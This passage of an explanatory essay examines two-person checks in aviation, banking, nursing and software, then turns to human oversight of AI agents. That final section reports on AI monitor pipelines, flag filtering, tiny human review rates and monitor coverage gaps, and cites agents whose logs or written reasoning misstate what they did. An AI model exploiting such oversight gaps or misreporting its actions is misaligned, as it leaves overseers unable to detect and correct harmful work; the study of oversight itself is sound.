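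The U.S. Air Force uses two-person teams to prevent or detect a wrong act by "a lone individual" (*Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*, 2020). Both members must know the task, be able to recognise an incorrect step promptly, and act at once to stop it, so a second person who is merely in the room doesn't qualify. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team.

Many airlines adopted a looser version after March 2015, when the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. They required a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever one pilot left, though the German airlines had dropped this rule by 2017. A flight attendant could open the door for the captain, but probably wouldn't notice if the remaining pilot entered the wrong altitude, and so would not count as a second person by the Air Force's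 standard.

### Peer checking and verification

Peer checking takes little effort and can stop a slip before it does any harm. For example, an operator says "I'm closing valve 12" and puts her hand on the valve, and her colleague reads the label and agrees. But he is checking her action against what she told him, so if the job calls for valve 21, he may still confirm valve 12.

Independent verification is meant to remove this reliance on the first person. The Department of Energy (1993), which runs the US government's nuclear sites, reasons that even a proficient operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

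Suppose an operator is preparing a cooling system for use after maintenance. She works through a list of valves and their required positions, sets each one and signs for it. Later, a verifier takes the list and walks the route without her. He finds each valve by the label on it and tests its position, for example by trying to turn a closed valve a little further shut. He signs only for what he has checked himself. If he finds a valve open that should be closed, he normally reports it and leaves it alone, because someone may have opened it for a reason and because closing it without reporting it would hide the mistake.

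Separating the two people in time and distance makes the check independent, but for some tasks a check made afterward comes too late. A jumper is a temporary wire that bypasses part of a circuit, and connecting one to the wrong terminals could shut down critical equipment at once. A throttle valve has to be partly open, and the verifier may need to watch someone set it to know how far it has turned. For such tasks, the two people use what the Department of Energy calls concurrent dual verification. Each identifies the component separately, they agree on the action, and then one performs it while the other watches.

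This differs from peer checking in that the verifier works out for himself which terminals are the right ones before he hears his colleague's answer, though the two checks look much alike to someone watching from across the room. The EU's AI Act will similarly require two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately.

A verifier also stops being independent once he helps with the work, as the Continental Express inspector did.

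### Separation of duties and payment approval

Accountants usually separate four duties: authorising a transaction, holding the money, recording what happened, and reconciling the records with the bank statement. A clerk with all four could invent a supplier, pay it and make the books balance. If a colleague does the reconciling, the clerk has to fool or recruit him. Small firms often don't have enough staff for this, so the owner may look through the statements instead.

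Maker-checker applies the same principle to a single payment. Suppose a customer instructs its bank to pay a supplier $48,000. The maker enters the supplier's name, account number and amount. The software holds the payment as pending and blocks her from releasing it. The checker opens it from his queue, compares it with the customer's instruction, and either releases it or sends it back. Large payments may need a third person, an arrangement bankers call "six eyes".

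How many errors the checker catches depends on what he looks at. If he reads only the maker's screen, he can see that $48,000 is a plausible sum, but not that the customer asked for $4,800. Some banks make the checker type in the amount from the original instruction without seeing the maker's figure, and the software compares the two. This is close to independent verification, although both people would still copy any mistake in the customer's instruction.

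### Review of a software change

In many software companies, a second engineer must approve each change to the code. The author submits the change with a short explanation. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, usually with the results of automated tests, and asks questions or requests corrections. The software that stores the code can block the change until someone other than the author approves it. It can also cancel the approval if the author edits the code afterwards, since otherwise a dishonest author could get a harmless version approved and then replace it.

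Code review is maker-checker applied to code instead of payments, and it has the same limits. The reviewer sees only what the author submitted, so he may miss a file that she forgot to change. He also relies on her explanation of what the code is for, so the review involves relaying information from requester to approver.

A code reviewer doesn't normally see the machines the code will run on either. A careful reviewer at Knight Capital might have asked why the new code reused an old flag. But he could not have caught the server the technician missed, because the technician had not yet installed anything. Someone had to check the servers after the installation to catch that mistake.

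### What each check protects against

The ratings below are judgements based on how each practice works, and don't measure how often people carry it out well. Reviewing a software change falls under maker-checker.

| Practice | A slip | A shared misunderstanding | A dishonest insider | An undocumented step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Fair, if both can judge the action | Weak | Strong, unless the two collude | Weak: both may know of it, but the next shift may not |
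| Peer checking | Good, if the slip is visible | Weak | Weak: the insider can wait until she is alone | Weak |
| Independent verification | Good, but the slip may already have done harm | Fair, if the verifier uses different evidence | Fair: finds altered equipment, but not copied secrets | Good for items on the list, none for the rest |
| Separation of duties | Fair, through later reconciliation | Fair, if the two sides keep separate records | Strong, unless people collude | Fair: the records may not match |
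| Maker-checker | Good, if the slip shows in the request | Weak | Strong, if nobody can bypass the software | Weak: the checker sees only the request |

The column on undocumented steps is the least reassuring. Even a verifier who had taken the inspector's list to the Boeing aircraft might not have looked for the missing bolts, because the list did not include them.

### Why two people can share a mistake

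A two-person rule makes it hard for an employee to act dishonestly, because she has to find an accomplice and may lose her job or go to prison if she asks the wrong person. The rule doesn't prevent an honest mistake that both employees learned from the same training course, because the second employee also believes the action is correct and will willingly approve it.

Locks, passwords and separate keys do nothing about this, because they control who can act, not what they think. The missile crew's authenticator is better because it gives each officer evidence that doesn't depend on the other's opinion, so it can expose a forged order. But if headquarters sent a correctly coded order by mistake, both officers would find it genuine, and so would the crew in the next launch centre.

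A shared misunderstanding makes a second check much less effective. Suppose two people each make a certain mistake in one job out of 100, independently of each other. Both will make it in one job out of 10,000. If, in one job out of 1,000, both have also learned the same wrong thing about the equipment, they will both be wrong in about 11 jobs out of 10,000. A third person who has learned the same wrong thing reduces this only to about 10, so adding more such people hardly helps, but adding one person who has read the manual might.

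### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, 2020

In 2020, Citibank administered a loan of about $1.8 billion to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay everything Revlon still owed them on the loan. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting case in federal court in Manhattan, described how this happened in his February 2021 ruling.

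Revlon was making a separate arrangement with some of its lenders, who had to be paid their interest while the rest of the loan continued. To do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to direct the principal, the sum originally lent, to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

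According to the bank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields on the screen, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". But everyone who handled the payment believed that filling in "principal" was enough.

Citibank used a six-eyes procedure. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only the "principal" field. The checker, another contractor in India, looked at the entry and thought it was right. He emailed the approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, to say that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

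The checker's email made the last review a primed check, in which the reviewer already knows the answer he is supposed to confirm. The email may not have mattered much here, since the manager held the same belief anyway and would probably have approved the entry without it.

The software gave the checker one more chance to stop the payment before releasing it. It warned him that funds would leave the bank and asked whether he wanted to continue, but it did not show the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so the warning, like the prompt in Hawaii, gave him no reason to stop, and he clicked "yes".

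The maker found the error the next morning, during a routine check of the previous day's transactions. The staff at first suspected that Flexcube had malfunctioned, because they were so sure the setting was correct.

The procedure was a sound defence against theft, since none of the three could have sent $900 million alone. But all three judged the payment by its settings, so for this error they performed the same check three times. Someone who compared the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due would have seen that it was more than 100 times too large, even without knowing what the fields meant. The morning check covered the result, but by then the lenders had the money.

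Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. Citibank won on appeal in September 2022. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), one of the appeal court's reasons was that the lenders should have suspected a mistake, because Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar and few people expected the company to repay it early. The firm's lawyer also found five mistaken transfers, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, that had become public since 2014. That count doesn't show how often approval fails, because banks have good reason to keep quiet about a mistake when they get the money back.

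## How often does a second person catch the error?

At Citibank, three people in turn let the same wrong payment through because they shared a false belief about the software. The value of a second checker depends on how often both people miss the same error. The simplest calculation assumes that this happens only by chance.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the harmful changes that an AI agent proposes to the customer database, and an equally careful colleague then checks every change she approves. If his misses are independent of hers, he misses 10% of the harmful changes she missed, so 1% of all the harmful changes get past both of them.

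This assumes that he is as likely to catch a change she missed as any other harmful change. He is often less likely to, because he trusts her judgement or is looking at the same misleading screen. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the other's more likely. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann proposed formulas for it. The formulas start from N, the share of errors the second person would miss when checking independently, and give the chance that he misses an error the first person missed.

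| Dependence | Chance that he misses what she missed | If N is 10% | Both miss, if she also misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | about 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | about 23% | about 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under one reading of the formula for high dependence, he repeats her miss half the time and checks as well as he would alone the other half. He repeats her miss one time in seven with moderate dependence and one time in 20 with low dependence.

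Training him helps much less when dependence is high. Suppose training reduces the share of harmful changes he would miss on his own to 1%. If their errors were independent, the share that got past both of them would fall from 1% to 0.1%. With high dependence, it would fall only from 5.5% to about 5.1%, because he would still repeat half of her misses. The company would probably gain more by having him look at the original evidence before he hears her answer.

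Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by expert judgement, not by measuring how pairs of people perform. Anyone who uses the formulas also has to judge which level of dependence applies. The formulas can show how quickly the benefit of a second check can shrink, but they can't predict how many errors a particular pair will miss.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never communicate, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the harmful changes are obvious, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other half are subtle, and each reviewer misses 60%. If their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss 36% of the subtle changes and almost none of the obvious ones, so the pair misses about 18% of all harmful changes. Multiplying their overall miss rates, which are 32.5% each, would wrongly give about 11%.

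### Double-checking on hospital wards

Most of the evidence on real second checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated only three as good. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

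The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric assessment and rehabilitation wards. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two of them checked and 2.98 when one did, a difference of roughly one error in every 1,160 doses. But the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and errors fell on all three wards during the study. In a trial of insulin injections, the researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from medical records in the other group. People tend to report fewer errors than the records contain, so the mismatch would make double-checking look better than it was.

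In their review, Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Both positions are consistent with the evidence in the review, since weak studies cannot establish whether a practice works.

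Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University who co-authored the review, later published a study with other colleagues in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to more than 1,500 children at a Sydney hospital. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) uses the results to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks.

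Where the hospital required a double-check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they did the check and 71 when they did not. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except giving a dose at the wrong time. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete double-check, so the comparison group was small and the study does not rule out a modest benefit. At the favourable end of the interval, double-checking would prevent about ten errors per 100 doses.

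For other medicines, the nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may check more attentively when they have a reason to. But nurses who ask for an optional check may also be more careful in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

The same problem affects a more favourable result from Brazil. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, examined 452 prescriptions at a university hospital. Patients missed doses on 11 of the 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked, compared with 27 of the other 192. The rate was 70% lower for double-checked prescriptions, although the paper describes the ratio of 0.30 as a 30% reduction. The researchers identified both the double-checks and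 the missed doses from nurses' written records. Nurses who reliably stamp the prescriptions they double-check may also reliably record each dose, so some of the doses counted as missed may have been given but not signed for.

### Did the nurses do the check as designed?

The Sydney hospital's policy called for independent checks, in which the two nurses do not share details of the medicine before or during the check, and included a flow chart of each nurse's steps. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, nurses checked 36 (1.0%) independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, in which one nurse told the other at least some of the details. The remaining 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none.

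The study is therefore evidence about primed checks. The researchers said that 36 independent checks were too few to tell whether independent checking works. A manager who looked only for two signatures would have thought the nurses were following the policy almost perfectly.

Other studies also find that nurses often leave out parts of the check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why this happens and what hospitals have done about it. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked at least 90% of the time on 11 of the 15 steps that observers recorded, but independently double-checked dose calculations only 30% of the time. This was arguably the worst step to omit, because a nurse who glances at a colleague's arithmetic can easily accept a mistake that she would probably catch by working out the dose herself.

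In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors before giving an opioid, participants typically completed only one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item completed most often.

The most common reasons for missed double checks are practical. In a survey of 48 children's nurses described by Zhao and colleagues, 41 named interruptions as an obstacle and 31 said a second nurse was often unavailable. Nurses elsewhere said they skipped the check when they knew the medicine well or trusted their colleague. Some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior nurses, and saw them skip checks too.

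Only four of the 14 studies tested a remedy. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems seemed to increase double-checking, but Zhao and colleagues call the evaluations limited and inconsistent. A reminder may also produce more signatures without making the checks more independent.

It matters whether a check failed because people did not do it or because it misses errors even when done properly. A hospital could address the first problem with more staff and a quieter room, but not the second. A check may also work only in conditions that staff can't create, in which case it will not protect many patients, however well it performs in an experiment. According to Westbrook, nurses who practised independent checks in a later trial overwhelmingly said that the checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

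### What happens when people check properly

In a simulation, researchers can plant errors and make sure that both nurses take part. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient. They randomly assigned half the pairs to give a medicine that required a double-check and the others to give one that required only a single check.

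Double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. All of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. Double-checking seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, a nurse raised a concern and her colleague wrongly reassured her or hurried her along.

The wrong-dose result is based on small numbers, comparing seven pairs with two. The groups also handled different medicines. The double-check group had insulin, which many nurses know to be dangerous, while the single-check group had the sedative midazolam. Some of the difference may therefore come from nurses being more careful with insulin, regardless of the double-check rule.

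The instructions for the check can matter more than the presence of a second nurse. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a 2010 simulation in which nurses used a checklist to check a colleague's work. They caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, but only 15% when it did not. Another study that ECRI lists had a detection rate of 95%, so no single figure describes how often a second person catches an error.

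Westbrook and other researchers tested independence more directly in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026. They paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with one nurse checking and others with both checking separately, in random order. The researchers planted errors that gave the nurses 640 chances to catch one.

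A single nurse caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs of nurses caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pairs should have caught about 89%, so the second nurse added only about half of the expected improvement. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 77.5%, almost exactly the pairs' actual rate, although the nurses were supposed to be checking independently.

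One close match does not validate the formula. Many of the planted errors may have been hard for anyone to see, like the subtle changes in the earlier example. However, the result shows that keeping two people from sharing their answers was not enough to make their misses independent.

Experience made a large difference to how much double-checking helped. Nurses with at least five years of clinical experience caught 82.5% of errors with an independent double-check and 63.2% alone. Less experienced nurses caught 67.0% with a double-check and 73.0% alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experienced nurses were not better at checking in general, since they caught fewer errors alone than their junior colleagues did.

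Even a scheme meant to guarantee a suitable second person can come to rely on whoever is available. A hospital emergency department in Hong Kong assigns senior nurses to check high-risk medicines. For *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 of these checkers and 11 of the nurses they check. Many said there were too few designated checkers on night shifts, and some found the rules unclear about which medicines needed a check. The department requires checkers to have at least five years of emergency experience, but the list of participants includes three checkers with less, one of whom had been there for under a year.

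### Less effort when responsibility is shared

In the 2026 trial, nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. They looked for the same kinds of error in both cases, but in a pair they knew that someone would check after them.

Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. They can do it without being lazy or even aware of it. If a colleague is about to check the same dose, a careful check seems less necessary, and a missed error no longer feels like one person's fault.

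Pairs of nurses caught more errors in the trial than nurses checking alone. Westbrook later reported that nurses were "10% less likely" to detect errors in pairs than when checking alone, but this figure appears to describe each nurse's individual performance, not the pair's combined performance.

For *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018), Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About 86% believed that double-checks could catch an individual's errors, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. That reassurance could also make a nurse less careful. About 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said some of their colleagues did.

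These answers do not measure how much effort anyone put in. People may notice a colleague's reliance more easily than their own, and nurses who trust the procedure have little reason to look for its failures. Even so, 45% said two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, so many of the nurses who believed in the practice also knew one of its main weaknesses.

Schwappach and colleagues also describe an Australian hospital that replaced double-checks with single checks. Its nurses strongly opposed the change beforehand, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and said they felt more accountable. This is consistent with the idea that sharing the check had reduced each nurse's sense of responsibility, but it doesn't show that the nurses made fewer errors after the change.

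### When one of the checkers is a machine

Two people who watch the same automated system may both rely on it, even if neither relies on the other. Psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Volunteers worked on a simulated flight task, alone or in crews of two, with an automated aid that monitored the system and gave instructions. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem that the other instruments showed, and sometimes it gave an instruction that they contradicted.

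Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the automated aid had failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. If both members had checked the instruments independently, crews should have made far fewer errors than people working alone. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not help them notice problems the aid had missed. Questioning an instruction is probably easier than noticing that a warning is missing.

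The experiment does not show exactly why a second person added so little. Both people may have trusted the aid, or they may have divided the work so that only one watched each instrument. Either way, the company in the database example could not assume that a second reviewer reading the same automated summary would catch what the summary omits.

A person can also loaf when a machine has done the first check. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek and two colleagues in Berlin asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed a robot had already inspected each board and marked the defects it found. Each image was blurred except where the participant moved a viewing window, so the researchers could see which parts people had looked at.

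The robot's marks were mostly right, but it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people who thought the robot had checked first found 3.3, so the share missed rose from 16% to 34%. If 16% is the miss rate for someone checking independently, 34% is between the rates that Swain and Guttmann's formulas give for moderate and high dependence.

Both groups looked at nearly all of each board, took a similar amount of time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. Timing them or tracking their gaze would not have revealed the difference. This resembles Bainbridge's observation that operators can write down readings without taking them in, though here the complacency developed within a single session.

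Using the robot could still have reduced the number of missed defects. If it missed one defect in ten, and people found its misses as often as they did in the experiment, about 3.4% of defects would get past both the robot and the person, compared with 16% for a person alone. Without the reduced attention, the figure would be lower still, at 1.6%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 21 people.

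### When another checker makes things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people or safeguards can make a system less safe. He gave three reasons: the additions can themselves cause a failure, each person may do less because others are there, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

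Guards at a nuclear site illustrate the first danger. Suppose each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, and any guard could do so alone. The chance that at least one would help is about 1% with ten guards and about 5% with 50. Adding guards could help stop an attack from outside, but it would also raise the risk of one from within.

A second person creates this danger only if that person can do harm alone, which a two-person rule prevents. But under the rule, one absent or mistaken person can block an urgently needed action. In Hawaii, for example, waiting for a second officer's approval might have delayed a real alert.

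Reduced effort alone rarely makes two reviewers worse than one. If one reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful changes, two independent reviewers would each have to miss more than about 32% to do worse together. But if sharing the work doubles the first reviewer's miss rate to 20%, and her colleague is much more likely to miss a change that she missed, about 11% get past them both, which is slightly worse than one careful reviewer working alone.

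Taking more risks can cancel the benefit of a second review even when both reviewers work hard. Suppose a second review halves the share of harmful changes that get through, and a manager responds by letting the agent make three times as many changes. If the same proportion of its changes are harmful, the number of harmful changes that reach the database rises by half, even though each change is safer than before.

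Checking also takes people away from other work. In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find her. A third of the Swiss nurses said they often felt distracted from their own work when a colleague called them to a double-check. If an interrupted nurse makes a mistake with another patient, a study that looks only at the checked dose would not link that mistake to the check.

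Removing a check is one way to test whether it does more harm than good. Westbrook describes a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. They followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This suggests that the mandatory check had not been preventing many errors there, but even a study of this size could miss a small rise in rare, fatal ones. The result also doesn't show that the check had been causing harm, which would require errors to fall after its removal.

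Other checks have worked better. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, summarise a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency doctors regularly checked each other's cases. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses. A colleague who goes over a case with the treating doctor knows the first answer but can question the reasoning behind it, which two nurses matching a label to a prescription may rarely have reason to do.

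Sagan's argument therefore applies to particular arrangements and doesn't show that one person is always better. It is much weaker when the second person can stop an action but not start one, looks at evidence the first person did not supply, and has enough time to do so. The first person also has to remain answerable for her own work, and managers must not take more risks because of the extra check. The Sydney nurses' written policy included some of these conditions, but on most doses the second nurse still heard part of the answer before she looked.

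## What changes when the work under review is done by an AI agent?

A person reviewing an AI agent's work usually has to judge it from text describing what the agent did, whereas a nurse double-checking a dose can read the label on the vial. Other software has often selected and shortened that text before the reviewer sees it.

Suppose the company's agent deletes customer accounts overnight that have been unused for five years. Forty of the accounts have unpaid invoices, and the database deletes the invoices too. An AI monitor reads the transcript, the full record of the agent's run, and flags the deletions. A second program filters the monitor's flags and keeps this one. An AI model then summarises the run for the reviewer: "The agent deleted inactive accounts and linked records." She expects linked records to be deleted with their accounts, so she closes the case. The finance manager, who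 owns the invoices, doesn't hear about it until the end of the month.

The summary was accurate, but the invoices appeared only in the transcript, which the reviewer had no particular reason to open.

### From the agent's action to a person's decision

Every step between the agent and the finance manager is a relay, even when the sender and the receiver are both programs.

The transcript is a better starting point than the records in many earlier accidents. Software automatically records the agent's commands and their results, whereas the evening mechanics on the Continental Express aircraft had no work cards to fill in. But a transcript contains what the agent and its tools reported, which may not match the state of the system. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered food through an agent whose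 log listed three items added to the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket contained only two of them.

The agent's explanations may be unreliable too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions. A transcript also leaves out anything people agreed elsewhere, such as a spoken instruction to wait for the backup.

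*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. Separate AI models read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is a concern and choose a response. Reviewers don't learn about runs that the monitor doesn't flag, so they can't tell whether those runs were harmless or the monitor missed something.

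A filter may then discard some of the flags. rud.is (2026), a personal blog, describes a second stage at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that removes false alarms before people see them. Such a filter saves reviewers a lot of time, but it can remove a real problem that resembles a common false alarm. Nobody will know how often this happens unless somebody checks a sample of the discarded flags.

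Anthropic's process also includes "recursive summarization", according to the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The term usually means that a model summarises parts of a long text and then summarises the summaries. If the first summaries replace "unpaid invoices" with "linked records", the model can't recover the original wording from them in the second round.

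The last relay is from the reviewer to the owner of the affected system, such as a finance manager. A reviewer may be able to stop an agent without knowing what depends on the records it changed. If she tells the manager only that she has stopped the agent, he may assume his data is safe. He may hear nothing if she expects whoever started the agent to tell him.

Small losses add up over these relays, as they do over several shifts, but the agent's transcript still exists. Unlike a night nurse, who can't recover what her colleague forgot to say before going home, the reviewer could have found the invoices in a few minutes if something had prompted her to look.

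### How much agent activity do people review?

Pistillo and colleagues compile figures that companies have published about their use of agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50.

One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, and from that rate Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then review one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million transcripts overall.

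They calculate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000). This doesn't show that OpenAI reviews more carefully than Anthropic, because OpenAI's rate counts runs sent for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people reviewed. The companies may also divide their agents' work into runs differently.

rud.is also gives a figure of about 50 reviews a week. But both accounts take it from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

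Reviewing only a tiny share of transcripts isn't necessarily poor oversight, because most of what agents do is probably harmless. Suppose a company's agents produce 20 seriously harmful transcripts in a week, and the monitor, the filter and the reviewers each catch 90% of those that reach them. Then 50 reviews would be enough for people to identify about 15 of the 20. But if there were 1,000 harmful transcripts, the monitor would flag 900 and reviewers would open at most 50 of them. The number of reviews is the same in both cases, so people can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

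The figures also cover only dedicated safety review. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists other kinds of monitoring, including informal monitoring by staff as they use the agents, monitoring of proposed code changes and security monitoring. An engineer who notices that her agent has deleted the wrong file is supervising it, but her check would not be counted among the 50 weekly reviews.

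Not all agent activity reaches a monitor. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment covers only its "most-used internal platform", and that OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitor at some point covers roughly half of the text that passes through its agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Both descriptions of Anthropic's coverage could be accurate if much of the work happens outside the main platform, but then an estimate of 50 to 100 million transcripts would be too low for the whole company.

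The companies have tested the automated steps more than the human ones. rud.is reports that a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several. Even this kind of testing may not cover a whole monitoring system. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that the testing described in the update covered only one key component.

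For the later steps of the review chain, Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. It is therefore unclear how often human reviewers recognise a real problem when one reaches them.

A correct decision can also come too late. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days in the early stages of a deployment. That may be soon enough to find a pattern of bad behaviour, but too late to prevent the loss of a database. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged a run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

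Pistillo and colleagues worry that a serious incident would overwhelm the reviewers, who at 50 flags a week could take years to clear 5,000. This probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times that many flags every week and the filter removes nearly all of them. Reviewers could also speed up in an emergency, as the report acknowledges. But if thousands of the flags were genuine, which harms people heard about first would in effect depend on the filter.

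The report was written to persuade American policymakers to require more disclosure, and its figures were chosen and combined to support that case. However, the companies published the underlying numbers voluntarily and had no obvious reason to understate how much human review they do.

### Do people find an agent's mistakes?

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and runs code. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, short summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a basket, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

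Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations. For six participants, the agent could not find the aquarium's youth price and used an estimate. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

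The researchers chose tasks that sometimes made the agent fail, so these rates don't show how often agents make mistakes at work. The rates also combine the agent's original mistake with the person's failure to correct it. But participants could see every action and the screenshots on the screen, and they still left errors uncorrected.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents at work. They found that reviewing the finished code was one of four kinds of supervision. Developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and watched it as it ran. Someone who helped write the plan should be better prepared to review the result than a colleague who sees the work only once it is finished.

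Developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests check only what somebody thought to test. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Others, as Mitchell and colleagues describe the findings, treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but the agent may not follow its plan.

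These shortcuts may be sensible for low-risk work, since a developer who checks every line may save little time by using an agent. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 had some experience with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

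Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will grow, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to developers who let an AI agent write all their code and so get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Their article is a position paper, and some of the evidence they cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. A study that followed the same reviewers for a year or two would test the claim more directly.

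### Do AI summaries help reviewers or mislead them?

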